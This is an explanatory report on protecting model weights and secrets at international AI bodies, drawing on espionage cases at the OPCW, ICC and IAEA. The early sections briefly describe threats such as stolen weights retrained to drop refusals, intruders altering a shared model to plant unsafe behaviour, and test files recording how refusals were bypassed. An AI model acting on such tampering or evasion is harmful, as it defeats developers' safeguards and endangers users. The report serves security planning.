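# Securing model weights and secrets at an international AI body in a host state

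## What would an international AI body have to protect, and from whom?

An international AI body is an organisation that several governments set up to build, test, inspect or coordinate artificial intelligence (AI). It has no territory of its own, so it relies on a host state, the country where it has its headquarters or computers. The organisation and the host sign a headquarters agreement, a treaty that sets the terms for immunities, access and protection. For example, the host in AfricanLII's *Annex I* promises an international centre immunity from legal process and from search. The host's police still patrol the street outside, and its companies supply the power and the telephone lines.

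The staff come from the member states, and some of those states spy on each other. A national laboratory can hire only citizens of its own country and have that country's security service investigate them, but an international laboratory cannot easily do either. How much this matters depends on what the body keeps on its computers.

### What a thief would gain

Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes a trained AI model work. During training, a large cluster of chips adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. Afterwards, anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without its developer. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out that training costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of running it grows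 with use. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost. The memo estimates that the leading training run of 2025 cost about $480 million and projects $6.6 billion for 2028, but warns that the method behind such figures has significant limitations. A developer also pays for all the experiments and failed attempts that come before that run.

Theft of the weights also ends the developer's control over how the stolen copy is used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off users, but a thief with the file can retrain the model to drop its refusals. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original file is still in place.

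An intruder might also want to change the model's weights. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research group's note on a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do practically all economically useful work more cheaply than people), includes a draft treaty. Under that draft, a model is "secure" if nobody can steal it, even with a state-level cyberattack, or realistically alter it into an unsafe one. The second condition matters a good deal for a shared model, because any behaviour an intruder planted would reach every member government that used it.

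Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models that let others reach the same capability more cheaply. Examples include a recipe for preparing training data and a technique for running a model on fewer chips. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier AI development relies mainly on trade secrets and much less on patents, because leading laboratories avoid revealing technical information. A stolen method may be worth more than a stolen model in the long run, because newer models will surpass the stolen one, while a good method can improve everything the thief trains afterwards. The thief needs chips and skilled engineers to profit from the method.

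Safety-test results are less obviously valuable. Testers look for dangerous abilities in a model, such as help with making biological weapons, and for ways around its safeguards. Some of what they find is public. Abecassis and colleagues quote Anthropic explaining that it put stricter protections on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out certain risks from the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such a statement doesn't help anyone build a weapon, but the test files behind it might, if they record which requests got dangerous answers and how the testers got past the refusals. Someone with those files and an ordinary customer account could get dangerous answers from the model without stealing the weights. A rival government would also learn from the files how far the developer had got.

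Finally, the body would have to protect confidential data that belongs to others. An inspector who checks whether a company has kept to a limit on training may need to know how many chips it owns, where they are and what they have been used for. A spy who stole such files on many companies would not have to break into each one, and a saboteur could use them to locate data centres. A leak would also damage the inspectorate, because companies and governments that no longer trusted it would tell it less.

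### A laboratory, an inspectorate or a secretariat

A multinational AI lab that trains its own models would hold their weights, along with algorithmic secrets and test results. It would probably also hold other people's data. Abecassis and colleagues propose that member states and companies pool proprietary datasets, and they want any agreement to protect the intellectual property that participants contribute.

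An inspectorate does not need to own any model weights. It holds declarations, inspection reports and test results, though its staff may get temporary access to a model during a test. A coordinating secretariat, which organises meetings and training courses and coordinates common standards, holds mostly correspondence. Its secrets are ordinary diplomatic ones, such as a government's negotiating position before a vote.

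One body can combine these jobs. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would need the joint project's approval to train a model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations, and they would have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project would therefore be a laboratory that also inspected its members, and it would store their companies' secrets alongside its own.

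### The two bodies founded in 2026

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is closest to a secretariat. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders and gives WAICO's legal form as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai. Iran, Vietnam and others signed within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows standardisation in China, listed 37 members in August, not including the United States or any European Union member state.

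Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has described the treaty, which confines WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's functions include matching supply with demand among members, building their AI capacity, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. A Council makes the decisions, with support from a Secretariat. Two thirds of the members make a quorum, and when consensus fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With the original 29 members, 14 votes would carry a decision at a session with the bare quorum of 20 (Magliveras says 13, which is just short of two thirds). Any state can join with the Council's approval, so under the general voting rule a single member could not keep out a state whose intelligence service it feared.

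The treaty takes effect after three ratifications. Mchunu (2026), in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in November that China's legislature had ratified the treaty and that the organisation had 38 founding members. This source is a post on a personal page, so it is weak evidence. The spokesman reportedly said that China was taking the lead in ratifying, which suggests that the treaty was not yet in force. Magliveras mentions no clause on confidential information or immunities, but he skips several articles, so the treaty may have one. None of the functions he lists requires the organisation to train frontier models (those at or near the best in the world).

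Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026. The initiative pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's statement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as non-profit and puts the private commitments at 800 million euros over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* (2026) reports total initial funding of over 1 billion euros, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

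The word "open" comes from Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's report. The summary also mentions research on new kinds of model, such as models of the physical world, and 100 million chip-hours of computing a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, fewer than half of the 24,000 that Abecassis and colleagues count in the German public supercomputer Jupiter. At a laboratory of that size and purpose, new methods would probably be more useful to a thief than any one set of weights. If the laboratory publishes both, as "open" might imply, it will have little to steal except work in progress and data lent by partners.

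EFAI's permanent seat and secrecy rules are unclear, as is its legal form beyond "non-profit" and "public-private". It launched in Paris, but its laboratory could be elsewhere. The legal form matters because an ordinary non-profit under national law would not normally have a headquarters agreement or the immunities that come with one.

No public evidence shows that either WAICO or EFAI holds secret frontier weights. WAICO has no evident reason to hold them, and EFAI has not started work. The most detailed material on a body that would hold such weights is in proposals.

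### Two proposals for a laboratory with secrets

Forethought published its note in January 2026 as work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The proposed body would be modelled on Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. It would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but the note leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan and China could join later as ordinary members.

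Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that refrain from frontier training and from aggression against members. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes, so the American share of the votes could exceed 52%. A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the note's appendix omits the founders' condition, and without it the United States could release the weights with the support of countries that had bought shares, even if every other founder objected. Neither the note's list of major decisions nor the draft treaty's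 mentions security rules or staff clearances, so by default the American majority would set them.

Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half on the territory of other founders. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches to shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. One or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would do the development under contract.

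The Oxford blueprint of November 2025 starts from the opposite political premise. Abecassis and colleagues write for "AI bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but without the scale to sustain frontier development alone, and want them to depend less on the United States and China. They do not list the members, name a seat or offer a voting formula, though they ask for quick decisions and for appointed managers who can act independently under the oversight of member states. They propose a few core facilities, fewer than the number of participating states, with some computing spread more widely. Some countries could take part as founders and others only as research partners, depending partly on national security risks. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. For illustration, Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing,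 which would require the body to protect the model weights.

Both plans put machines in several countries, so the body would have several host states to worry about. Forethought says an international project could be harder to secure than a purely American government project because it would have more participants, but could be more secure than private companies because governments would be more involved. It also expects a monopoly on frontier development to make the weights easier to secure. Forethought gives no evidence for these claims. The claim about more participants seems the safest, since every additional member brings people and buildings that an intelligence service can target.

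### The possible thieves

States outside the body have the most obvious motive to steal from it, particularly if it controls a technology they cannot get elsewhere. Forethought proposes offering non-members in good standing cheap, restricted access to the models and a share of the equity, partly to discourage theft and espionage. States not in good standing would get nothing and would lose all AI-related trade, which would give them more reason to steal. Some of these states would also be among the most capable attackers, the kind that Security Level 5, the top of a scale from the research organisation RAND, is meant to withstand.

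Member states already have access to the body through their delegates, their seconded staff and the research findings it shares with them. A member might still want more than its share, for example to help a company at home or to prepare for the partnership breaking up. Forethought worries mostly about the body's largest member.

That member would also be the main host. The note describes a case in which the United States takes full control of the data centres once they have produced artificial general intelligence. The shutdown switches and divided weights are meant to guard against this. The building is on the host's own soil, so the host does not need to break in from abroad, and it may be able to pressure the local firms that maintain the machines.

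Suppliers' ordinary work brings them close to the secrets. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign company renting out computing power could leave data and algorithms without security guarantees, insert vulnerabilities, manipulate a model's behaviour or have to cut off access in a political crisis. They advise the partnership to rent as little computing power as possible, though it might begin by renting. Even if the partnership owned its data centres, it would still depend on suppliers, because the chips would in practice be American. In Forethought's plan, the contractor is also a supplier, and its engineers would know the methods better than any government.

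Individuals may act for money, out of conviction, or because a government has threatened their family. Criminal hackers could attack from outside. The harder cases are those in which researchers carry secrets between jobs without stealing anything in the usual sense. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, and they hope to "call home" many of those now abroad. A researcher who returns from a Californian company brings some of its algorithmic secrets, and can later take the new laboratory's secrets to the next employer.

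## What have intelligence services done to international organisations in The Hague?

Several governments would like to see the files of two organisations based in The Hague. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether states make or use chemical weapons, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people accused of war crimes and other grave offences. *Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Minister of the Interior, gives the presence of international organisations as one reason why foreign states spy in the Netherlands.

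Both organisations resemble an AI inspectorate, though neither holds anything like model weights. They keep confidential evidence about states, employ people of many nationalities and rely on the host state's police and intelligence services for protection outside their premises.

### The hired car beside the OPCW

In April 2018 the OPCW was checking Britain's analysis of the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. It was also due to analyse a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, according to the UK government's *Minister for Europe statement*. Russia is a member of the OPCW, so its diplomats already had ordinary dealings with the organisation.

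Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, landed at Schiphol airport on 10 April. A Russian embassy official accompanied them there. The four carried diplomatic passports with almost identical serial numbers, as DutchNews.nl (2018) reported from the Dutch government's later press conference. A blog post on signals intelligence, *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), identifies two of them, Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov, as the hackers. The other two, Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin, were there to support the hackers with traditional spying.

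On 11 April the men hired a Citroën C3 and scouted the area around the OPCW. Dutch intelligence officers were already watching them, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*, a news agency report. The Russians based themselves at the Marriott hotel next door and parked in its car park, with an antenna in the boot pointed at the OPCW.

This was a close-access operation, meaning one that needs people or equipment physically near the target. Someone in a neighbouring car park can often pick up a building's Wi-Fi signal. According to the blog post, the equipment in the boot could break into Wi-Fi connections from a distance, identify the users and capture their login details. Serebriakov's backpack held more antennas, signal boosters and a Wi-Fi Pineapple, a device costing about $100 that imitates a legitimate wireless network so that people connect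 to it by mistake. With a working login, hackers in Moscow could have continued the operation without the team in The Hague.

The GRU seems to use this method when remote hacking fails. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* describes the pattern in its summary of an indictment of seven GRU officers, including these four. GRU hackers in Russia first sent deceptive emails to steal passwords. If that did not work, or if the stolen accounts could not open the right files, a team travelled to the target's location.

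The fullest official account of the operation is the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), a letter to parliament from the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld. The Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, intervened at about 4.30 pm on Friday 13 April. Bijleveld wrote that the Russians were still preparing to hack the OPCW's networks, so this team probably took nothing. The men tried to destroy their phones when the officers confronted them. They had €20,000 and $20,000 in cash, the rubbish from their hotel room and a receipt for a taxi from GRU headquarters. The MIVD kept their equipment and escorted them out of the country that day.

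The GRU continued to target the OPCW after the expulsion. The UK government says that GRU hackers working from Russia targeted the OPCW's computers in April and, in May, sent its employees emails that claimed to be from the Swiss federal authorities. It describes these as attempted intrusions. The OPCW therefore still had to defend its network once the people in the car park were gone.

### Expulsion without a trial

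Onno Eichelsheim, the head of the MIVD, decided not to arrest the men. He told the broadcaster RTL that this was a counter-intelligence operation with no police investigation behind it, and that he wanted the threat gone as quickly as possible, according to NL Times' *Intelligence service boss wanted Russian spies out of NL* (2018). Bijleveld added that an arrest requires a criminal offence and that the men had not yet committed one. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, also defended the decision, saying that this was "not a criminal inquiry", according to Dawn's *Dutch PM defends decision not to arrest Russian spies* (2018). RTL reported that the men's passports gave them no diplomatic immunity in the Netherlands because they were not accredited there.

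The blog post suggests that governments also send each other's spies home in the hope that their own will be returned the same way. It also discusses why the MIVD did not let the hack run for a while to learn which files the Russians wanted. The service may simply have wanted to prevent any attack on an international organisation, and might have acted differently if the target had been a Dutch agency. If so, the OPCW benefited from the host's restraint, because a host more interested in intelligence than in protecting the OPCW's files could have let the theft happen.

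Because the Dutch authorities moved fast, no Dutch court examined the evidence. The American indictment is an accusation, and the US Department of Justice notes that the defendants are presumed innocent. The motive is also partly inferred from timing. Eichelsheim said that the seized equipment did not show why the GRU had chosen the OPCW, according to The National's *Russian agents hacked OPCW a week after Douma attack*.

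Russia denies that there was an operation. According to RFE/RL, its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the trip "routine" and said that the men had hidden from nobody and had visited the Russian embassy. He said the Dutch detained them without explanation, refused to let them contact the embassy and then asked them to leave. According to VOA News, he also said they were testing the embassy's computer systems. That would account for the technical equipment and perhaps for the passports, but it doesn't explain why they needed to aim an antenna at the OPCW from a car boot. The Dutch version is much more convincing, even though nearly all the evidence for it comes from governments that were accusing Russia.

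The Dutch government kept the affair quiet for almost six months. On 4 October 2018 it published the officers' names and photographs and summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires. It also briefed the OPCW's director-general, according to UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack*. Bijleveld told parliament that publishing such findings was unusual, but that exposing the officers would make it harder for them to work abroad again. She also wrote that the Netherlands, as host, has a particular responsibility to let international organisations work freely and safely.

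### What the same team had done in Lausanne

Bijleveld reported that the equipment left in The Hague had also been used by the GRU in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia. According to the UK government, one laptop had connected to the Wi-Fi of the Alpha Palmiers hotel in Lausanne in September 2016, when the World Anti-Doping Agency was holding a conference there. That summer, an investigation for the agency had described a Russian state doping programme, and sports federations had then excluded about 111 Russian athletes from the Rio Olympics.

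According to the indictment, Morenets and Serebriakov travelled to Lausanne with their Wi-Fi equipment on 18 September 2016 and, around the following day, broke into the network of a hotel that was hosting the conference. They used it to access the laptop of a hotel guest, a senior official from the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport, and stole the official's login details. Other GRU officers used those details to enter the centre's network in Canada, where they ran a tool that extracts stored passwords in scrambled form.

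A month earlier, in Rio de Janeiro, Morenets and Serebriakov had targeted Wi-Fi networks that anti-doping officials used. The GRU captured an International Olympic Committee official's login details and used them to read medical and anti-doping records in the World Anti-Doping Agency's database. A supposed activist group, the Fancy Bears' Hack Team, then published private information on about 250 athletes from almost 30 countries. Prosecutors say that the GRU ran the group and altered some of the agency's documents before releasing them. An inspectorate whose files were stolen and published this way might have to prove which versions were genuine.

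Nobody stopped the team in Lausanne, but data from the equipment seized in The Hague 19 months later matched the hotel and dates of the attack on the Canadian official's laptop. The Swiss attorney general's office afterwards helped the American investigation.

After The Hague, the team had planned to return to Switzerland to target a laboratory in Spiez that was analysing chemical agents for the OPCW, including the one used in Salisbury. An inspectorate that sends samples or data to outside specialists depends on their security too, but its own security officers have little control over the Wi-Fi at a laboratory or conference hotel.

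### The intern with a Brazilian passport

The Dutch general intelligence service, the AIVD, announced in June 2022 that it had stopped a GRU officer from starting an internship at the ICC. He was travelling as Viktor Muller Ferreira, a Brazilian born in 1989, but AIVD (2022) identified him as Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov, a Russian born in 1985. Such officers, known as "illegals", live abroad for years under a foreign identity, without the protection of an embassy post. The AIVD pointed out that an officer posing as another nationality can get information that would be closed to a Russian. A Brazilian passport was an advantage at the ICC because Brazil is a member of the court and Russia is not.

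Building the identity took more than a decade. An FBI agent's affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov* gives the details. A Brazilian birth certificate in Ferreira's name, dated October 2009, names a real Brazilian woman as his mother. Her death certificate is dated March 2010. Cherkasov first entered Brazil in June 2010 on his Russian passport, and that September he fraudulently obtained Brazilian identity papers. He flew to The Hague eleven and a half years later.

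Cherkasov kept a five-page life story in Portuguese, apparently to memorise. It included childhood smells and explained his looks and accent with the claim that his schoolmates had called him a gringo. In 2018 he won a place on a master's course at Johns Hopkins University in Washington. US officials gave him a tourist visa and then a student visa, and he paid the university more than $119,500 for tuition, board and other costs. The FBI agent infers from his messages that Russian intelligence supplied money for this. From January 2020 he applied for jobs at the United Nations, the ICC, American companies whose posts required a security clearance, and the US government.

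In March 2022 Cherkasov drafted a message to his handlers saying he had "passed the security checks of ICC". This is his own claim, and the FBI agent does not describe the checks. The post was an unpaid six-month trial as a junior analyst in the section for preliminary examinations. In the same message he said he was buying a flat to get the proof of residence he needed to apply for Portuguese citizenship. The FBI agent believes he wanted that citizenship so that he could apply to work at the court.

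Investigators later found many problems with the story. A close relative of his supposed mother had never heard of her having a child. The hospital where he claimed to have been born no longer existed, and Brazilian police found no documents to support the birth. A Brazilian driving licence in Ferreira's name carried a photograph of someone else. A 2008 picture on a Russian social network was tagged with his real name, Cherkasov. In 2021 he had emailed his partner a medical report in that name from a clinic in Kaliningrad, his birthplace.

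An employer could have found very little of this. Finding it requires interviewing a stranger's relatives, searching another country's registers or reading private email, and a court's personnel office has no power to do most of that. The ICC might have noticed one contradiction, but only if it had both a university essay and a Brazilian death record. Cherkasov told Johns Hopkins in the essay that he had lost his parents early in childhood, but Ferreira would have been about 20 when the woman on his birth certificate died. A government's vetting service could have asked Brazil for help, but it would first have needed a reason to doubt a genuine Brazilian passport.

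Cherkasov left Brazil around 31 March 2022. The AIVD had sent the Dutch immigration service an official report naming him as a threat to national security. On 1 April, border officials at Schiphol refused him entry and put him on the first flight back. The AIVD informed the ICC, and Brazilian police arrested him when he landed.

The AIVD may have had help finding Cherkasov. The Washington Post reported, citing Western security officials, that the Dutch had acted on information from the FBI (quoted in emptywheel's *The Yahoos in Brazil Identified in Sergey Cherkasov’s Complaint*). CBS News noted that the American complaint contains no explanation of what alerted the Dutch. The FBI's involvement is plausible, but the claim rests on anonymous officials.

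Cherkasov took nothing from the court because he never started his internship. The AIVD believed that, once inside, he could have gathered intelligence, recruited colleagues, found a way into the court's computers and perhaps influenced criminal cases. The court had recently begun investigating war crimes in Ukraine. He would have had these opportunities as an intern, so an AI laboratory could not safely limit its checks to senior researchers.

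A Brazilian court convicted him of fraud in July 2022 and sentenced him to 15 years in prison, which an appeals court later cut to a little over five. The spying is less firmly established. The Dutch and Brazilian authorities concluded that he was a spy, and the United States charged him with spying in a complaint of March 2023. Russia confirmed that he was its citizen and requested his extradition for drug trafficking, but the FBI said it had no evidence for that charge. The United States also requested his extradition, according to Justice Info's *Brazil authorizes expulsion of Russian accused of espionage*.

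Eckel reports in *Brazil Orders Russian Man Who Spent Years As 'Deep-Cover' Agent* that a Brazilian judge has since ordered his deportation. Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Clears an Alleged Russian Spy's Path Home. The US Objects* that the order, which appeared in early July 2026, clears the way for his return to Moscow over American objections. If he goes, the Russian services will regain an experienced officer, but his face and methods are now public.

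### Intrusions into the court's computers

Much less is public about the attacks on the ICC's network. In August 2023 the court's prosecutor warned that hackers could obstruct justice by altering its data or leaking confidential information. The court announced a breach the following month, according to Steinbrecher's *ICC data breach (2023)*. It later called this "a targeted and sophisticated attack with the objective of espionage", as quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Latest cyber-attack ‘contained’, says ICC* (2025), but did not name an attacker.

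A second attack on the International Criminal Court came in late June 2025. The court said in *ICC detects and contains new sophisticated cyber security incident* (2025) that its "alert and response mechanisms" had quickly discovered and contained it. The court promised to analyse the damage but did not elaborate on the impact or a possible motive, according to The Independent's *International Criminal Court hit with cyber security attack* (2025). Containment means that the intruders could not go further, but they may already have copied something.

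The court may have said so little because announcing which files an intruder reached could endanger witnesses, and describing how the intruder got in could help the next attacker. An international AI body would face the same choice about how much to disclose after a break-in, and it would be harder because member governments would want to know whether their own companies' secrets had been stolen.

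In 2024 the Guardian and other outlets reported that Israeli intelligence services had spied on the International Criminal Court (ICC) for years. Israel denied it. The evidence is weaker than in the OPCW case, where the Dutch showed photographs of the hacking equipment. If the reports are right, the ICC has had to worry about spying by states friendly with the Netherlands as well as by Russia.

### Who noticed

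Host or allied services were decisive wherever the spy had to come to The Hague in person. Dutch officers were following the GRU team at least two days before the car's equipment could do any harm. In *Russian cyber operation disrupted*, the Dutch Ministry of Defence acknowledges help from the AIVD and British services. None of the governments involved credits the OPCW's own guards or technicians with spotting anything. It is still unclear how the MIVD knew, though the blog post mentions that the MIVD may have intercepted calls to Moscow from a GRU officer at the embassy. By Cherkasov's own account, the employer in his case had already approved him.

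The organisations could hardly have done this work themselves. An international body can hire guards and train its staff, but it cannot tap an embassy's telephones, follow a hired car through a city or turn a passenger back at an airport. It can monitor its own computers if it has enough money and skill, and the ICC says that it found the 2025 intrusion itself. An AI laboratory could also keep its model weights on machines with no wireless connection, which the GRU team's antenna could not have reached. The team could still have targeted the email and laptops that researchers use to discuss algorithmic secrets.

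These cases are a poor guide to how often such protection works. The public knows about the car and the intern because the Dutch caught them and chose to publish, whereas an operation that succeeded undetected would not be announced. The link to the hotel in Lausanne, for example, emerged only because the same officers took the same laptop to The Hague.

The OPCW and the ICC also benefited because the Netherlands, Britain and the United States wanted Russia to fail and had their own reasons to expose the GRU. A body with both Russia and the United States as members would need its host to stop an American team as quickly as a Russian one. The host would also have to do this without a tip-off, because an ally that shares intelligence about the GRU is unlikely to warn the host about its own operation.

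## What have intelligence services done to international organisations in Vienna?

Vienna hosts more than 40 international organisations, according to the Austrian foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, in ABC News' *Austria tightens laws against spying to protect the international organizations it hosts* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, is the one that most resembles an AI inspectorate. Its inspectors measure material, take samples, install cameras and seals, and confirm that plants match the designs their owners declared.

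Inspections give the IAEA detailed knowledge of countries' nuclear technology, especially Iran's. In 2024, inspectors carried out 493 inspections in Iran and checked plant designs there 144 times, according to agency figures cited in an Iranian government note that the IAEA published, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

The agency also holds papers that might help another government build a bomb. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that it has all of Iran's "nuclear archive", the files on past weapons work that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

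The United States, Germany, Russia and Iran all belong to the IAEA, and all four appear in accounts of spying on Vienna's organisations.

### Iran and the inspectors' questions

In a 2025 report, the IAEA said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" highly confidential IAEA documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, a news agency report. The IAEA's report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), went to member states on 31 May 2025. The IAEA's board had asked in November 2024 for a full account of Iran's cooperation with the agency.

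The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that the matter dated back a few years. When they asked whether the documents were Iranian papers that Israel had seized and given to the agency, he said no, and mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments. If he was describing what Iran obtained, other governments lost secrets too. According to Albright and colleagues, the documents included questions that inspectors planned to ask on future visits.

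*Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Iranian military and nuclear officials obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials made notes on the reports and discussed how to respond to the agency's investigations, including by falsifying company records and clearing sites before inspectors arrived.

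The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers* gives more details from the investigation. One agency document reached Iranian officials on 19 May 2004. It contained what the IAEA knew about a heavy-water production site near Arak and listed 18 questions the agency intended to ask. The site mattered because reactors that use heavy water can make plutonium for weapons. Iran's intelligence service gave officials three days' warning to prepare for an inspection there. In another case, a senior official pressed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in the nuclear programme, to give the IAEA an explanation for a changed date in the liquidation of a uranium mining company.

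David Albright, one of the analysts quoted above, told the Journal that Iran could admit what the agency already knew, volunteer what it would soon discover and hide the rest better. Inspectors often test a government's honesty by asking about things they already know. The test fails if the government knows what they have found. Similarly, a company that had read an AI inspectorate's notes could declare the chips that inspectors knew about and keep quiet about another data centre.

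Advance warning also gives the inspected party time to remove evidence. Albright and colleagues write that Iran cleared Lavisan-Shian, a former headquarters of its weapons programme, so thoroughly that inspectors who arrived in June 2004 could not take environmental samples. They also say that Iran hastily demolished buildings near an explosives test site at Marivan after the IAEA first asked for access in 2019. Iran says that the city authorities took over Lavisan-Shian for an expressway and that scrap metal scavengers demolished the building at Marivan. No public evidence links either clearance to stolen documents. If the agency's suspicions about Marivan are correct, its own request for access gave Iran enough warning. With similar warning, an AI company could delete its training records much faster than Iran could demolish a building.

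The 2022 investigation is weakened by its source. The Journal got the documents from the intelligence service of a Middle Eastern country that opposes Iran's nuclear programme, and that service could choose what to show. However, a former IAEA official told the newspaper that the agency documents were authentic, and Israel released a set of them on 31 May 2022 (Crisis Group, 2022). The IAEA's own finding three years later makes the acquisition much more credible, although it may concern the same papers rather than a second theft.

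Iran called the accusation slander, complained that the agency had presented no proof and demanded that it withdraw the claim. The complaint has some merit, because the agency's report does not explain how Iran got the documents. Iranian officials at the time credited "intelligence methods", according to Norman and Rasmussen. That could mean a recruited employee, a delegation that passed on its copy, a hacked computer or a search of an inspector's luggage in Iran. The theft may not have happened in Vienna at all, in which case Austria's security services had little chance of stopping it. The public learned of the loss more than a decade later, because Israel stole the Tehran archive containing the evidence that reached the Journal.

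### Iran's accusation that the agency informed Israel

In June 2025 Iran accused the IAEA of leaking confidential information to Israel. TASS, the Russian state news agency, relayed a report by Iran's Fars agency, which cited a source in Iranian intelligence. The source said Iran had captured secret Israeli files showing that the IAEA passed Tehran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence services. The IAEA had also allegedly given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. In November 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, was still accusing Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Anadolu Agency's *İran*.

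Grossi has rejected a closely related charge, that the agency gave Israel information to help it attack Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. He called such accusations "lies", according to The Jerusalem Post.

The papers Iran published seem to offer little support for its claim. One looks like a plan for a university panel discussion involving a former Israeli envoy to the IAEA, according to Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. The Jerusalem Post found that some of the supposed evidence was public information about Grossi's visits. Both outlets are Israeli and so not neutral, but Iran has the burden of proof, and citing an unnamed intelligence source does not meet it.

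Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports a different claim by Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib. He alleged that Israel had spied on the agency, and said that the captured files included photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family. The allegation is also unproven, but easier to believe, because Israel has a strong interest in what inspectors find in Iran and would not need Grossi's help to spy on him. The result for Iran would be much the same, since its letters could reach Israel whether the agency handed them over or lost them.

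The IAEA's use of intelligence from member states makes suspicion hard to dispel. In its note to the agency, Iran complained that much of the case against it rested on Israeli material, which it called forged and which the agency had not shown it. The agency has good reasons to withhold such material, because showing it could expose a source or reveal how much the inspectors know. But withholding it lets an accused government dismiss the agency's conclusions as the work of its enemies. Iran has also rejected some inspectors from three European states, as the agency's rules allow, and said it could not be expected to trust them fully.

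An AI inspectorate would probably also rely on tips from national intelligence services, for example about an undeclared data centre. It could record which employee opened which file to help investigate leaks, but these records could not rule out that an employee had described a file to a friend at an embassy.

### Eavesdropping by the United States and Germany

In December 2004 the Washington Post reported, citing American officials, that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of phone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats while the agency was investigating Iran. It was searching them for material that might help to remove him. The officials said they had found no evidence of serious wrongdoing, though some in the administration thought the calls showed he was too helpful to Iran. He won a third term the following year.

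The report did not establish how the Americans had intercepted the calls. The IAEA had lost the privacy of its conversations with a government it was inspecting, and the public found out only because officials talked to a newspaper. Losing that privacy is serious for a director who must persuade a suspicious government to allow inspections, even if no technical secret is lost.

In June 2018 the Austrian newspaper Der Standard and the magazine Profil published details of a target list from the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. The list covered 1999 to 2006 and contained about 2,000 telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses in Austria, some of which belonged to international organisations, including the IAEA. What the BND actually collected is unknown, because the list only records what it wanted to intercept. Austria's president and chancellor publicly asked Germany for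 an explanation. The Dutch had responded far more harshly to the GRU team in The Hague two months earlier, but they had caught that team in the act, while Austria was dealing with an old target list from a friendly neighbour.

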